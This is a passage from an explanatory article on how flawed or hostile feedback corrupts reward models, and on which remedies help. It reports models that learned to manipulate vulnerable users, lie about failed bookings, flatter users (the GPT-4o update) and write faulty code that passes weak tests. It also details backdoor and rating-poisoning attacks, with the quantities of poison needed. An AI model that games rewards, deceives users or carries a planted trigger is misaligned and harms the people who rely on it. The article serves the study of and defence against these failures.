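- It agreed with users' political views, however extreme.

The researchers set up the simulated users to reward such answers, so the experiment doesn't show how often real users would. But in a further test in the therapy setting, even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to give it to them while treating the others properly.

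A minority this small can matter because the share p in the formula applies to each kind of conversation separately. Suppose 90% of ratings from vulnerable users favour the harmful answer, but only 5% of ratings from everyone else do. If 2% of users are vulnerable, p is about 0.07 overall. But if a conversation reveals that the user is vulnerable, p is 0.9 for conversations of that kind, and the harmful answer scores 2.2 higher than the alternative.

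Such behaviour is also hard to find before release. Models trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the training set. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings. In the booking task, however, the policy stopped lying about failed bookings and began to talk users out of booking.

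Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are harder to exploit in this way because the policy usually has no information about the person who will rate an answer. It can learn only tricks that work on the average rater.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

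The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It did not say how much each change had contributed. It also suspected that the model's memory of past conversations had made the sycophancy worse in some cases. OpenAI had said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

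The checks before release did not stop the update. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and the model did well on its general tests. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to an A/B test in which users liked it. Such tests measure, among other things, the same thumbs-up ratings that the new reward used, so if users reward flattery, the tests favour the flattering version too. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems block a release even when the metrics are good.

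Unlike vote gaming, this involved no attacker, and nobody had to file more than their fair share of ratings.

### Reward models learned from ordinary conversations

User feedback can also produce a good reward model if developers clean it carefully. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a language model look for signs of satisfaction in the messages users sent after each answer in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In a sample of 10,000 messages, 82% contained no clear opinion of the answer, 17% were negative and only 1% were positive. The team looked for subtler signs, such as a relevant follow-up question, and collected 186,000 labelled answers.

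Their 8-billion-parameter reward model did about as well as conventional ones overall. It scored lower on one standard benchmark (86.0%, against 95.1% for the best competitor) but had the highest score on a test that pairs correct answers with more attractively written wrong ones. This suggests users penalize some well-written mistakes, at least those they notice.

One kind of label was badly wrong. Users often complained when a chatbot correctly refused a dangerous request. The team found and corrected 572 such complaints, only about 0.3% of the data, and the effect on the smaller, 4-billion-parameter version was large:

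| Test | Without the correction | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers a refusal when the request is dangerous | 28.5% | 90.4% |
| Prefers a helpful answer when the request is harmless | 97.0% | 72.0% |

The correction fixed one error but made the opposite one more common. Peng and colleagues emphasise the fix, but a policy trained on the corrected model might refuse too many harmless requests. The example also shows that a few hundred consistent labels can have a large effect when little other data covers the same situation.

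The team used the reward model to train a policy but did not retrain the reward model on that policy's conversations. As a next step, they suggest reward models that keep learning from new conversations. In such a refresh, users would be the raters.

### Attackers who plant ratings

Hostile raters can give wrong ratings regardless of what the policy does. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated paid raters who wrote harmful requests containing a secret word and marked the more harmful answer as better. The raters' aim was to turn the word into a backdoor trigger that would make the finished chatbot comply with any harmful request.

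Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons (212 of about 42,500) was enough to corrupt a 7-billion-parameter reward model. It scored the safe answer higher in only 42.5% of test pairs with the secret word, down from 73.3%. As with the malware backdoors, accuracy on ordinary inputs did not fall.

Getting the backdoor into the policy took about ten times as much poison. At the usual settings, the secret word worked on the policy only when about 5% of the comparisons, roughly 2,100, were poisoned. A rate of 3% was enough when the attack covered a single topic or when policy training lasted twice as long, though in that case the backdoor was weaker. Rando and Tramèr think 5% may be impractical for a real attacker. They also assumed that nobody checked the ratings and that the developers reused the attacker's requests during policy training, which gave the policy a chance to learn what the secret word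 did.

They used an existing set of comparisons and did not refresh the reward model. New ratings would probably not remove such a backdoor, because honest users don't type the secret word and honest raters would rarely see the behaviour it triggers.

An ordinary user has less control than these raters. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies an attack in which a user chooses the requests and clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but the model writes every answer. The user approves the false claims that the model happens to produce. The developer later trains on these ratings together with everyone else's, and the model changes for all users.

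The attack worked well on multiple-choice questions. When 200 of 2,000 ratings were poisoned, a 7-billion-parameter model endorsed a false claim about an invented animal up to 65% of the time, compared with 5% before. When 100 poisoned ratings about financial news were added to 10,000 honest ones, the model chose the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% before.

The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. It wrote insecure code in 60% of solutions after 200 poisoned ratings, but it did not repeat the false claims about the animal or the news with up to 2,000 poisoned ratings in a set of 5,000. With 5,000 poisoned ratings out of 10,000, it produced false content only 16% of the time. Hillel and colleagues call the effect under a second training method comparable, but they report only 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open answers.

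Both methods trained the policy directly on the ratings, without a separate reward model. The attack therefore avoided the step where most of Rando and Tramèr's poison lost its effect, so the success rates may not apply to a refreshed reward model.

Hillel and colleagues found that success depended mainly on the number of poisoned ratings and much less on their share of the total. The preference formula suggests why. If 200 honest users rate a topic and 10% of them prefer the false claim, an attacker needs more than 160 ratings to give it a majority. If only 10 honest users rate the topic, nine are enough. Honest ratings on other topics hardly matter, just as ordinary mail did little to protect rare words in SpamBayes.

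### Which remedy corrects which error

| Source of the wrong ratings | Better-informed raters | Checkable outcomes | Limits per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest raters whom the policy misleads | correct the errors they can find | correct the errors the check covers | no effect |
| Users who reward what pleases them | help if they judge accuracy and harm | help with facts, not with tone | little effect |
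| Attackers | help if they rate the same answers | protect answers that can be checked | raise the number of accounts needed |
| Main cost | time and pay | few tasks have a complete check | lost honest ratings |

The reward model can learn the correct order even if some raters are poorly informed. Suppose 80% of raters who don't check an answer prefer the misleading one, while everyone who checks chooses correctly. If a quarter of the raters check, p is 0.6 and the reward model learns the mistake. If half check, p is 0.4 and it learns the correct order. The threshold is 37.5% of raters checking, where p is 0.5.

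Checking is slow and expensive, however. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, readers earned $1.50 to $3 for each three-minute judgement, and the correct answers had come from three to five people working without a time limit. At three minutes each, 1,000 comparisons take 50 hours. If five people spend 20 minutes on each comparison, the total is about 1,670 hours. Each round of refreshing also requires new ratings. People may not be the best raters for mathematics and programming. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of reward models, found language models more efficient and reliable than its human annotators on such tasks, but a language model used as a rater may share the policy's mistakes.

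Developers can also collect several ratings of each comparison and estimate how reliable each rater is, as *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) proposes. The method accounts for hostile raters as well as careless ones, but it multiplies the labelling cost. It would also probably fail when the policy misleads most raters in the same way, because the few who answer correctly would look unreliable.

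Single comparisons from anonymous raters reveal even less. If 60% of the choices favour an answer, every rater may lean slightly towards it, or 60% of them may always choose it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices are not enough to identify such groups of raters, and that raters would have to rank at least three answers.

Checkable outcomes avoid the problem of persuasion. When Wen and colleagues trained a policy on true correctness, it became more accurate, and its wrong outputs misled people far less often. But the check has to be thorough, because a policy rewarded for passing two simple tests learned to write faulty programs that passed them. The programming problems had 34 tests each on average, and someone had to write them. Some checks take almost no effort, such as reading a booking system's record to see whether a booking succeeded, but no such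 record exists for advice to a distressed user.

Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from making sycophancy more common. Developers have to recognise which requests contain a false belief, or the penalty will also apply to answers that agree with users who are right. OpenAI said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should count against advice that people later regret, but such feedback arrives long after the answer.

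Limiting the number of ratings per user works only against people who supply many. With a cap of one rating per account, the attacker who planted 100 ratings about financial news would need 100 accounts. The cap would not have prevented the GPT-4o problem if many users had each approved a flattering answer once. It would also discard honest ratings, as similar caps do for spam reports. But Peng and colleagues found that, with the same amount of data, reward models trained on ratings from ten times as many users were consistently better. A service with plenty of ratings might therefore lose little by taking fewer from each person.
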